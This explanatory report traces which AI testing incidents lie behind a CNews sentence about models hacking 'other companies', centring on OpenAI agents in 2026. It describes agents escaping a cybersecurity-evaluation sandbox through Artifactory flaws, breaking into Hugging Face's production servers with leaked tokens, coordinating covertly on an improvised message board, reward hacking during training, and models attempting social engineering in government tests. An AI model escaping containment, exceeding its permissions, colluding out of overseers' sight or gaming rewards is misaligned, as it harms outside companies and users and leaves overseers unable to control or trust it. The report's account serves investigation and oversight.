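# The AI testing incidents behind CNews's report on Geoffrey Hinton's call to ban superintelligence, September 2026

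## What CNews wrote and what Hinton had said

The Russian technology news site CNews published *«Крестный отец ИИ» призвал запретить сверхмощные нейросети* ("'Godfather of AI' calls for a ban on super-powerful neural networks") at 10:02 on 8 September 2026. The "godfather" is Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist who received the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on artificial neural networks, the technique behind today's chatbots. The day before the article appeared, Hinton had warned that losing control of superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks, could lead to human extinction.

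The article opens with three sentences in bold. The first two give Hinton's views. In the third, CNews claims that neural networks belonging to several technology giants had earlier gone out of control during testing and carried out unauthorised actions, and that among other things they "взламывали ИТ-системы других компаний" ("broke into the IT systems of other companies"). CNews names no companies and gives no dates in this paragraph. Over the summer of 2026, AI developers and a British government institute had made public several cases that the site may have had in mind. These cases differ a good deal in what the models did and to whom.

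### "Other companies" and "each other's"

A stronger version of the claim has also circulated, that the models broke into each other's companies. CNews wrote "других компаний" ("other companies"), which means companies other than those whose models broke in. It did not use "друг друга", the everyday Russian phrase for "each other".

The two versions describe different events. "Each other's" is true only if at least two AI developers each had a model inside the other's systems. A reader would reasonably picture rival laboratories' software attacking one another, and might wonder whether somebody had planned it. The printed wording is true if the victims were simply outside firms, which may have had no part in the test and no warning of it. A victim could still be an AI company. Hugging Face, which agents from OpenAI (the developer of ChatGPT) attacked in July, runs a platform where developers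 share AI models. But the phrase does not imply that the attacks were mutual.

Two smaller points of grammar also affect which incidents would match CNews's sentence. The verb "взламывали" is in the imperfective past, which here most naturally describes something that happened more than once, and "companies" is plural, so the site seems to have meant several break-ins at several firms. The words "в том числе" ("including") present the break-ins as one kind of unauthorised action, without attributing them to each of the giants. Read strictly, the sentence would be true if models from several giants had misbehaved in tests and only some of those models had broken into anything. Most readers will take it to mean that several giants' models did the hacking, which is the more natural reading but harder to satisfy.

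### Hinton's statement of 7 September

The Times and the Daily Mail both covered Hinton's statement. ИноСМИ's *«Крестный отец ИИ» выступил с пугающим прогнозом* (2026), a Russian translation of Shivali Best's Daily Mail article, is fuller than the short items in other Russian outlets. Hinton argued that developing superintelligence now would be extremely reckless because there is no scientific consensus on whether anyone can keep it under control and develop it safely. He also warned that if humans lose control of an AI more intelligent than they are, the consequences could be catastrophic, up to and including extinction. *Крестный отец ИИ предупредил о риске разработки суперинтеллекта для человечества*, an article based on The Times from the Russian state broadcaster's news site Вести.Ру, has "extremely unwise" instead of "extremely reckless" but otherwise agrees with the ИноСМИ version.

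Hinton does not put a probability on extinction here, but argues that nobody knows whether control is possible and that a mistake might be impossible to undo. By contrast, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate in May 2025 that European-style regulation would be a disaster. A month earlier, he had said that nobody can devise safeguards for AI before problems arise. Hinton's reply, which ИноСМИ dates to the previous year, was that people must resist those in the industry who want no AI regulation at all. The two men disagree over whether to wait for problems, which is sensible only if engineers can repair the faults afterwards.

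The words that the two sites quote contain no explicit call for a ban and don't mention tests or break-ins. The call for a ban comes from the purpose of the statement, which was to support a bill in the British parliament. Hinton was writing about systems that nobody has yet built, whereas the third sentence in CNews concerns models that companies were already testing. According to ПРАЙМ's *Человеку будет труднее контролировать ИИ, предупредил эксперт* (2026), Hinton had also discussed the difficulty of controlling AI on a separate occasion a month before.

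### The bill

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against developing superintelligence, wrote the bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, as its *UK ASI Draft Bill* explains. It published the text on 7 September, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), and the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented the bill to the House of Commons the next day. At 13:17 GMT on 8 September, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) still described the presentation as upcoming, so the CNews article came out before Sobel presented the bill.

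ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by the danger it poses to the state, whereas most definitions compare a machine's abilities with a person's. An AI system qualifies if it can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert or render ineffective the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. It would be a crime to develop such a system on purpose or to act with reckless disregard for the risk of developing one. Individuals would face up to life in prison. Companies would face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, with further daily fines if the offence continued. Courts would normally have to order the model destroyed.

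The draft also covers what it calls precursors, meaning resources, skills and lines of research that bring superintelligence closer. These include computing power, automated AI research and "cybersecurity attack capability", which ControlAI defines as the ability to gain unauthorised access to information systems without meaningful human direction of the important steps. This is close to what CNews described. A model that breaks into a company nobody told it to attack has shown a very similar skill, although a lawyer could argue over how much direction the testers gave by setting the task. Under the draft, activities designed to materially improve the skill count as helping to develop superintelligence. A court judging recklessness would have to consider whether the developer had failed to act on warnings or test results. The incidents would therefore bear on the bill even though no model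 involved in them was a superintelligence.

The bill is unlikely to become law. It is a private member's bill, introduced by an individual MP rather than the government. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, from the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, says such bills very rarely pass. Figueiredo reported that the government did not consider a ban the "right approach", though it was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. Support in parliament had been growing. During the summer, Sobel put the number of parliamentarians backing ControlAI's campaign at over 125. The Daily Mail, in the translation by ИноСМИ, later gave ControlAI's count as more than 135, from different parties.

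### Who connected the incidents with the statement

CNews attributes the views in the first two bold sentences to Hinton, with "Hinton believes" and "by his estimate". The third sentence is in the site's own voice, with no attribution or quotation marks.

Five other Russian-language reports of the same statement don't mention an incident in testing. RT published *«Крёстный отец» ИИ предупредил о риске для людей при разработке сверхинтеллекта* (2026) at 21:12 on 7 September, and Вести.Ру and ИноСМИ followed within about half an hour. The Kazan newspaper Вечерняя Казань published *Ученый предупредил об опасности потери контроля над нейросетями* (2026) overnight. *Создатель нейросетей предупредил* (Верстова, 2026), by Arina Verstova of the Russian broadcaster Fifth Channel, came closest, with a headline about AI getting out of control, but the article covers only Hinton's warning and career.

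One report, *«Крестный отец ИИ» предупредил о риске уничтожения человечества* from the Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az, did give names. It seems to have come out some hours after the CNews article. It says that hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped a test environment between May and July, broke into Hugging Face and got into a second service, Modal. It also says that two other models, Mythos 5 from the American developer Anthropic and Muse Spark from Meta, reached the internet without permission and carried out cyberattacks. Vesti.az cites The Times for Hinton's warning but gives no source for the incidents.

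That list is the closest available explanation of the CNews sentence, but it only shows how another newsroom, Vesti.az, filled in the phrase "several technology giants" at about the same time, not what CNews meant. The two sites may have drawn on the same background, and The Times may have supplied it. Of the six outlets here that cite the newspaper for the statement, two mention incidents and four do not. Short news items often omit background, so the four omissions are only weak evidence against The Times as the source. An editor at each site may also have remembered the summer's news.

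The incidents had been linked to the bill before either article appeared. Sobel, the MP sponsoring the bill, announced it over the summer in The House's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*. He argued for it by citing the Hugging Face attack, writing that OpenAI's systems had "autonomously hacked a different company" and calling this an early warning shot. He described the victim much as CNews later would. Out-Law also mentioned the bill alongside recent disclosures by AI companies and the UK institute, as background to warnings from financial regulators. CNews was not alone in putting the two subjects together, but a reader who moves quickly from its second bold sentence to the third could still think Hinton had made the claim about break-ins.

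### How a test can reach a real company

An AI model by itself only produces output, mostly text. An *AI agent* is a program that connects a model to tools, such as a command line or a browser, so that it can work on a task over many steps. The model writes a command, the program runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command based on that result. This can go on for hours without a person approving each step.

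A *cybersecurity evaluation* tests how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. Testers typically build a practice target, such as a server with a known weakness and a secret file, and tell the model to get the file. They score the result and compare models. Developers run these tests partly to find out how dangerous a model would be if a criminal used it.

Testers therefore often ask a model to break into a computer, so a hack during a test is no sign that anything went wrong. It matters which computer the model broke into, because commands that correctly solve the task on the practice server can be an intrusion on a stranger's. An *unauthorised action* is one that neither the model's operator nor the owner of the affected system had allowed.

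Testers run the agent in a *sandbox*, a computing environment that they intend to seal off from real systems. An agent can break out by exploiting a flaw in the sandbox. It can also get out because of a *misconfiguration*, a human error in the setup such as leaving internet access on by mistake. In that case, the agent can reach a real company without breaking any barrier, perhaps while its instructions still describe everything around it as a simulation.

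A model can end up inside a stranger's network through either an escape or a misconfiguration. The difference may matter little to the network's owner, but it matters a lot when judging whether the model was "out of control". An escape suggests that the model defeated the people trying to contain it, while a misconfiguration suggests that they had not contained it in the first place, which leaves open whether the model should have noticed and stopped.

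### The tests for a match

Each part of the CNews sentence gives a condition that an incident can pass or fail.

| Words in the sentence | In English | What an incident needs |
|---|---|---|
| "Ранее" | earlier | It was public before 10:02 on 8 September 2026 |
| "нейронные сети" of "технологических гигантов" | neural networks of technology giants | The model came from a technology company |
| "во время тестирования" | during testing | The model acted in a test, not in ordinary use by customers |
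| "несанкционированные действия" | unauthorised actions | Neither the operator nor the system's owner had allowed the action |
| "ИТ-системы других компаний" | IT systems of other companies | The model got into a system of a company other than its developer |

The journalist could only have meant an incident that had been disclosed by the time of writing. This rules out a July break-in if the company first admitted it on 9 September, however well it otherwise fits.

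The third condition does not specify who ran the test, so a case can meet it if a government institute or an outside contractor tested a company's model. The fifth condition excludes agents that break into their own developer's computers and models that deceive a person without entering any system. It also excludes attacks on software projects that volunteers maintain, which are real intrusions on outsiders but not on a company.

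"Several giants" applies to the incidents as a group, so a single incident need not involve more than one developer. Together they must involve at least two, though three would fit the Russian better, since "сразу нескольких" ("several at once") puts some stress on the number.

### What CNews had already reported

Two of the site's articles from August show what its newsroom knew when it published the sentence. The later one, CNews' *ИИ-модели сговаривались устроить побег и заметали за собой следы* (2026), appeared on 27 August, twelve days before the Hinton article. Citing Reuters, it describes the July attack on Hugging Face and two new investigations of it, one by OpenAI and one by the independent research groups METR and Redwood Research. CNews wrote that about 700 OpenAI agents had left an isolated environment and attacked the "стороннюю" ("outside" or "third-party") platform Hugging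 Face. That adjective is consistent with the phrase "other companies" in the 8 September article. The picture caption describes the agents as models that had gone out of control, using the same Russian expression as the 8 September sentence.

In the same article, CNews distinguishes the attack on Hugging Face from two incidents on 19 July in which agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure. In one, they used a flaw in a test computer to escape the test environment. In the other, they stole OpenAI credentials and interfered with the company's cloud systems. Because CNews had already distinguished a developer's own systems from an outsider's, "other companies" is less likely to have been a careless choice of words.

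The earlier article, CNews' *ИИ Claude и ChatGPT притворяются людьми* (2026), appeared on 5 August and covers tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models. In these tests, models from OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond what the scenario allowed and tried social engineering, or manipulating people into giving help or access. CNews wrote in a subheading that AI models are getting out of control, so it used the expression for Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's. The article of 27 August refers back to this one, which suggests that the newsroom saw them as parts of one story.

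The repeated expression is weak evidence. "Выходить из-под контроля" is as ordinary in Russian as "get out of control" is in English, and Верстова used it in a headline that was not about any incident. CNews's earlier reporting is better evidence. By 27 August the site had published an account of an attack that meets all five conditions in the table, so whoever wrote the September sentence very probably had Hugging Face in mind.

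The August articles describe one developer whose agents broke into one outside company, and a second developer whose model misbehaved in a government test. On the strict reading of "including", two developers would be enough to support the plural "giants", but the sentence would still require a second company as a victim. On the natural reading, it would also require a second developer whose model broke into a company. Anthropic and Meta, the other two developers on the list from Vesti.az, are the obvious places to look for further incidents.

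## The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and on 21 July OpenAI admitted they were its own. The fullest account is the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published on 26 August after an investigation with outside advisers. Its description of the main events matches Hugging Face's statements.

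### The target and the test

Besides AI models, Hugging Face hosts datasets, some public and some private to their uploaders. Its servers automatically process uploaded datasets, so they routinely open files made by strangers. Researchers also use the site to store tests for AI models, sometimes with the solutions.

OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent has to exploit a weakness in software to retrieve a hidden answer, known as a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of the technical report, there were 198 tasks that none of the company's models had ever solved, and some of these may have no known solution. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop people from using its models for dangerous hacking, because it wanted to measure a model's full hacking ability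 and choose suitable safeguards before a release.

The test ran on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a timeline from Hugging Face, according to which ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in running the test. Hugging Face was not a target in the test and learned of the agents only when it caught them.

The break-in involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI calls Internal Model 1. Customers could already use GPT-5.6 Sol, but the copies in the test ran with fewer safeguards than the customer version. OpenAI (2026) described Internal Model 1 as "even more capable" and "pre-release" in its first statement, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*. A week later it added that the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. According to the technical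 report, the prototype was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. News reports of "a stronger unreleased model" are accurate, but they could be misread as describing a product about to launch.

Internal Model 1 did most of the damage, but one GPT-5.6 Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face server and another read ten protected rows of an evaluation dataset.

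### How the agents reached the internet

The sandbox had no direct connection to the internet. So that agents could install the software packages they needed, OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a JFrog program that downloads and stores packages. The agents could send requests to Artifactory, which could reach the internet. They exploited flaws in the program to make it contact other websites and send back the results.

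They first managed this on 26 May, during training runs for new research models. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run also gained administrator control of Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory, which failed late on 4 July. Staff investigated the next day and found signs of the takeover. They took Artifactory offline, rebuilt it and closed the routes they knew about. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

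Shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were back on the internet, reading a public bug-tracking page. They had regained access through another flaw in Artifactory, a zero-day, which means the software's maker did not yet know about it.

The agents escaped from the sandbox rather than getting out through a misconfiguration. But the containment was weak, because sandboxed agents could reach a shared program that was connected to the internet and had already failed once in the same way.

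Some of OpenAI's agents had also misused Hugging Face accounts in May, before the July break-in. On 13 May, an agent with permitted web access was looking for a missing file and used a login token that a Hugging Face user had exposed online. On 26 May, other agents used exposed tokens to create a repository on the site and set up a relay for web traffic. OpenAI found no evidence that the 26 May episode was connected to the July break-in.

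### From leaked tokens to production servers

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, dating from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* says the campaign lasted roughly four and a half days. The agents spent only part of that time inside Hugging Face.

The agents inferred that Hugging Face might host material about their test, and on 8 July they began looking for it. On 9 July they took over a test application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base for what followed. The next day an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' working access tokens in a public dataset on the site. Anyone who held a token could upload files in its owner's name.

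The agents got into Hugging Face's own systems on 11 July. One of them uploaded a dataset designed to exploit the servers that process such files, and at 04:38 UTC a server returned some of its confidential credentials. At 16:07 UTC agents ran their first command on a server. In under 13 hours they went from access to one server to administrator-level access in several clusters (groups of machines managed together).

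Over the rest of the weekend the agents gathered credentials for databases, cloud accounts, the staff messaging system and the company's private network. On 13 July they changed a private code repository and opened a draft request to merge the change, which never reached the live service.

By the end, agents had run code on 41 production servers, which operate the live service, and had full control of at least one. They had also downloaded four private code repositories. They took much less from customers. Hugging Face counted five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym or with CyberGym, a related test. The only customer records the agents read were technical data about search queries. In one of the larger thefts OpenAI described, agents downloaded a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file from a user's account and brought it back to OpenAI's test environment.

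Agents put some private material on public pages. They encrypted a smaller CyberGym archive, split it into five parts and uploaded the parts to a public dataset. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent copied rows, apparently only a few, from a private dataset into a public one.

Hugging Face reported that no other customer-facing models, datasets or apps were affected, and that the software packages it publishes were clean. That finding depends on the records it could recover. The agents had encrypted many of their commands, and Hugging Face deciphered most but not all of them.

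### Who noticed first

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its monitoring system, which uses a language model to separate real warnings from routine noise, flagged the attack, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, began replacing credentials and reported the incident to law enforcement.

Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but not which model the system used. It suggested either a commercial model that somebody had tricked into ignoring its restrictions or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. The models belonged to OpenAI, which had lifted the restrictions itself for a test.

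The investigators first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of attack commands. They switched to an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, running on Hugging Face's machines. As late as 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) attributed the attack only to an AI agent framework.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's investigation began on 19 July, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by Artifactory accounts at 12:03 UTC. The alert concerned separate attacks on OpenAI's own systems, which CNews later reported. In those attacks, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator control of a cluster. OpenAI says the attacks did not contribute to the break-in at Hugging Face.

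On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. When they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory program and the same outside storage account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the point when OpenAI realised what had happened. His source is a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference in August.

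OpenAI published a statement the next day, saying that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That fairly describes the alert on 19 July, but a hurried reader could conclude that OpenAI had caught the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged in the same statement that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the agents on its own systems.

OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July, and on 25 July it halted all training and use of Internal Model 1.

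### How long OpenAI was unaware

Published accounts differ on how long OpenAI took to find out. Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78* reports that the models were on the internet for "several days" before the company realised. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signals that OpenAI had missed since May. The answer depends on where one starts counting, and the dates in the technical report are precise enough to resolve most of the disagreement.

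| Starting point | Date | Days until OpenAI made the connection on 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| Agents first reach the internet through Artifactory | 26 May | 55 |
| A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity in the research network | 27 June | 23 |
| Agents regain internet access after the rebuild | 8 July | 12 |
| Agents first obtain secrets from a Hugging Face server | 11 July | 9 |
| Last action in Hugging Face's reconstruction | 13 July | 7 |

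OpenAI therefore did not learn of the break-in at Hugging Face for nine days, by which time the intrusion had been over for a week.

The longer figures measure different periods. OpenAI took eight weeks from its agents' first unintended internet access to discover the break-in at Hugging Face, but it knew about some of the agents' behaviour during that time. In late May an internal team had seen an agent communicating through Artifactory, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June the on-call staff looked at a related alert and let the run continue. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know how significant the agents' earlier behaviour was. The company has conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. That seems an understatement, given that staff had already taken Artifactory offline once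 after agents seized control of it.

Forlini (2026) wrote in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* that OpenAI gave an in-depth account "three long weeks" after the hack. That figure does not indicate when OpenAI found out. The company had admitted responsibility about two weeks before it gave that account.

### The other services

In an update to its first statement on 28 July, OpenAI wrote that the agents had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident. They used one account to relay traffic and stage attacks, used another to store data, and only read information in the other two. The update does not name the services. It also mentions a few more accounts that agents accessed during other evaluations.

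The technical report describes two cases in detail, which are probably the relay and the storage account. In the first, agents gained full control of the container, a walled-off environment, that ran a customer's application on Modal. Modal confirmed that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". The agents therefore got into a customer's application on Modal's service, and Vesti.az's statement that they got into Modal needs correcting.

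OpenAI calls the second service Organization 1. One of its users had leaked a login, which agents found in a public archive. From 9 to 13 July they used that person's account to store stolen credentials and attack tools. OpenAI found no evidence that the agents had affected Organization 1's systems or data beyond the account.

*AISN #78* says that the agents "hacked other companies" besides Hugging Face, which is more than these documents support. OpenAI describes intrusions into individual users' accounts and software, and reports no other case in this incident in which agents took over a service provider's own systems. Using a stranger's leaked login is still unauthorised access, though, and at Modal the agents then ran their own commands.

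### ChatGPT users' images and later disclosures

OpenAI's August report states that the July activity did not affect its customers' data. On 25 September, however, the company disclosed that its agents had posted images from ChatGPT users online. Oreskovic reported in Fortune that there were 53 images (*OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users*, 2026).

The images came from OpenAI's data for training models, which had been through a process meant to remove names and other identifying details. They belonged to people who had not opted out of having their ChatGPT data used for training, according to *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026). Agents put the images on hosting sites under links that were not publicly listed. OpenAI had most of them removed and was still working on the rest. It did not say whether the images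 showed real people or were AI-generated, which makes it hard to judge how serious the leak was.

It is also unclear whether the leak was part of the Hugging Face incident. Oreskovic wrote that the images could be part of it or completely separate. OpenAI declined to say when the agents had posted them, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*. A summary of the company's update, *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), places the transfers in OpenAI's research environment before the company introduced the safeguards described in the technical report. The transfers could therefore have happened in July or earlier. If the images were part of the July incident, OpenAI's August assurance about customer data was wrong. For now, it is safer to treat them as a separate leak.

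The images came to light during a broad review of what OpenAI's agents had been doing online. By late September, OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations. Reuters counted more than 15 incidents that OpenAI, outside researchers or the Australian prime minister had made public since July. OpenAI's running disclosure page, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, still describes Hugging Face as the most severe case the company has identified.

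*OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 9 September that independent researchers had found traces of what appeared to be OpenAI's agents on a dozen more sites. The researchers attributed the traces to a separate group of agents, which were allowed to use the web and so had no sandbox to escape. These agents had reused other people's access keys to query an FBI site for public crime statistics, and had left links for one another on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. Nolan dates the Hugging Face attack to August, but both companies' records date it to July.

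Later in September, Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI's agents had broken into a government health data portal in June. *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) then reported that agents had used public keys to read US Census data and had reposted data from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator.

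These reports all came too late for the CNews article, but one related discovery came out in time. The week before Nolan's report, the same researchers had identified agents leaving unauthorised messages on a German wiki, which is not the same as breaking into a company's IT systems.

### Whether the attack matches the CNews sentence

The primary documents confirm that the Hugging Face attack meets each condition in the CNews sentence. OpenAI had acknowledged the attack seven weeks before the article appeared. The agents broke in during an evaluation, although OpenAI's models had first found a way onto the internet during training. The access was unauthorised in the ordinary sense, whatever its status under US law. OpenAI had set the agents to attack practice software and had tried to keep them off the internet, and Hugging Face had given nobody permission to enter its servers. Schneier asked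 why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking. The agents ran commands on Hugging Face's production servers and took its source code, so they had broken into the company itself as well as misusing its customers' accounts.

Nothing found so far shows Hugging Face's models attacking OpenAI in return, so the attack does not support the "each other's" version of the claim. According to its timeline, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs while stopping the intrusion, from the outside environment they were using as a base. This is the closest thing to a counter-attack, but the environment belonged to Modal's customer, not to OpenAI.

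The plural "companies" is harder to match to this incident. Hugging Face is the only company whose own systems the agents clearly entered. Modal's customer would be a second victim if it was a business, but OpenAI describes it only as a customer, and Hugging Face only as a user of an infrastructure provider. A journalist who had read that the agents broke into Modal could still have written "other companies" with only this incident in mind.

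## What investigators found about the OpenAI agents

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published its technical report on the attack, and METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research group that tests advanced AI models, worked with Redwood Research, another AI safety group. OpenAI wanted to know how its agents had got out and why its safeguards had failed, while the outside team studied how the agents reasoned and worked together. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) compares the two documents, which run to 37 and 91 pages.

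The two investigations agree on most of the facts, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because OpenAI drew partly on the outside team's work and the outside team relied on records that OpenAI supplied. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to verify its claims.

### OpenAI's investigation

OpenAI's staff investigated with help from outside lawyers and the security company CrowdStrike, which checked key findings. Because OpenAI owned the models, it could examine material that no outsider saw, including their training. Its researchers searched millions of past attempts at tasks for signs of similar behaviour. For each attempt, they could read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes down as it works, as well as its actions and final answer.

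OpenAI says its report concentrates on technical lessons. A separate review of how staff respond to warning signs during training and testing was still under way, so the report includes little about why people let the agents continue in June. OpenAI also acknowledges that hindsight helped it search for this kind of behaviour.

OpenAI blames a rare combination of circumstances: some of the ExploitGym tasks were apparently impossible, the agents kept at them for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from what they had been asked to do. The figures support this. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents were also more likely to join these discussions the longer OpenAI let them work.

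According to METR, ExploitGym's creators put the share of impossible tasks higher, at roughly 30–40%. They count a task as impossible if an agent cannot get the flag through the weakness the task names. An agent may still get it another way, so both figures could be right.

The more troubling findings concern training. Developers train these models partly by rewarding successful attempts, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever it did, including cheating. This problem is known as *reward hacking*. In one example from OpenAI, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way into where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, but the site had no setting for that, so the agent took administrator rights on its machine and changed the time. Probing of this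 kind became more common during one of the training runs behind Internal Model 1.

The agents' habit of contacting one another seems to have a similar origin. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official messaging tool, and its researchers think this habit carried over to settings where the tool was switched off. On 12 May, an agent in training could not get a protein database file, so it left a note in Artifactory, OpenAI's package store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents began finding such notes and adding their own. In the training run OpenAI examined most closely, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply.

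The behaviors behind the July attack were not new. OpenAI says training had been rewarding some of them before the test began. The company calls the attack an "outlier scenario", which may be a fair description of the combination of events.

OpenAI also argues that its customers have better protection. After the incident it built a test of how often a model breaks into infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the software and standing instructions it uses in its products. It says the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI describes some of the experiments as preliminary, and it is easier to show that a safeguard would have caught an attack when the details of the attack are already known.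 The outside team had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards.

### The outside investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research carried out the outside investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which METR valued at roughly $400,000.

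The investigators had a copy of the main message board that the agents had improvised in Artifactory after OpenAI rebuilt it in early July. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them extremely long, each recording one agent's actions and unedited chain of thought.

The investigators needed three visits to obtain transcripts covering most of the agents' activity on the board. On the first, they received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second, they found that these covered only a minority of the activity connected with the attack. OpenAI checked and put the share at roughly 30%. It then invited them back and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. To test the new set, the investigators took 100 messages at random and could match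 99 to an agent in the set. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of what these agents did on the board between 7 and 13 July.

Three people could not read so much material in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and then checked samples by hand. The investigators acknowledge that these AI assistants made errors that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an assistant failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive. The team saw no sign that the assistants were lying, but could not rule it out. It also could not question Internal Model 1, because OpenAI had taken the model out of use.

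METR lists several other limits:

- OpenAI defined the period under review as 26 June to 13 July. Virtually all the transcripts date from 7 July or later, and the later break-ins to OpenAI's own systems were excluded.
- The team and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. These left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern and how well OpenAI had investigated.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication. It allowed only thirty direct extracts from the agents' reasoning, so the authors paraphrased others. They say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.
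- The authors did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and admit that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their findings.

A commenter on the LessWrong forum's version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* called the investigation's terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. That would be better, but OpenAI did let outsiders read over a thousand records of its models' reasoning within weeks of a serious failure, and the team used this access to correct its initial understanding.

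### From one rogue agent to hundreds

Early coverage often blamed a single agent. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (30 July 2026) attributed the breach to "the rogue AI agent". CTech, an Israeli technology site, cited a Reuters report that "one of [OpenAI's] autonomous agents" had escaped from the company's test environment.

OpenAI's first statement allowed this reading. OpenAI wrote that Hugging Face had contained "an AI agent", and in the next sentence attributed the incident to "a combination of OpenAI models". A developer can run the same model as thousands of separate agents at once, each with its own task and its own memory of what it has done. Two models were involved in July, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents.

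The figures that replaced the single agent come from the outside investigation, and each counts something different.

About 1,200 agents, a small fraction of those in the test, found and used the main message board between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July. OpenAI had meant to keep every agent isolated from the others.

The agents exchanged **more than 70,000 messages and files** in that time. The raw copy of the board contains about 1.2 million entries, but most are fragments of files that the agents had cut up to fit. Pieced together, the entries come to around 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, plus some that the investigators could not classify. Much of this traffic had nothing to do with Hugging Face. METR estimates that even on the afternoon of 11 July, when the attack was well under way, only about 60% of the traffic concerned it.

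**About 700 agents** joined the attack. The investigators counted them by having GPT-5.6 Sol search the transcripts for agents that attacked Hugging Face's systems or did something that clearly served the attack, such as looking online for exposed Hugging Face credentials. An agent could therefore be counted without entering a Hugging Face server. Roughly 95% of these agents ran on Internal Model 1 and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

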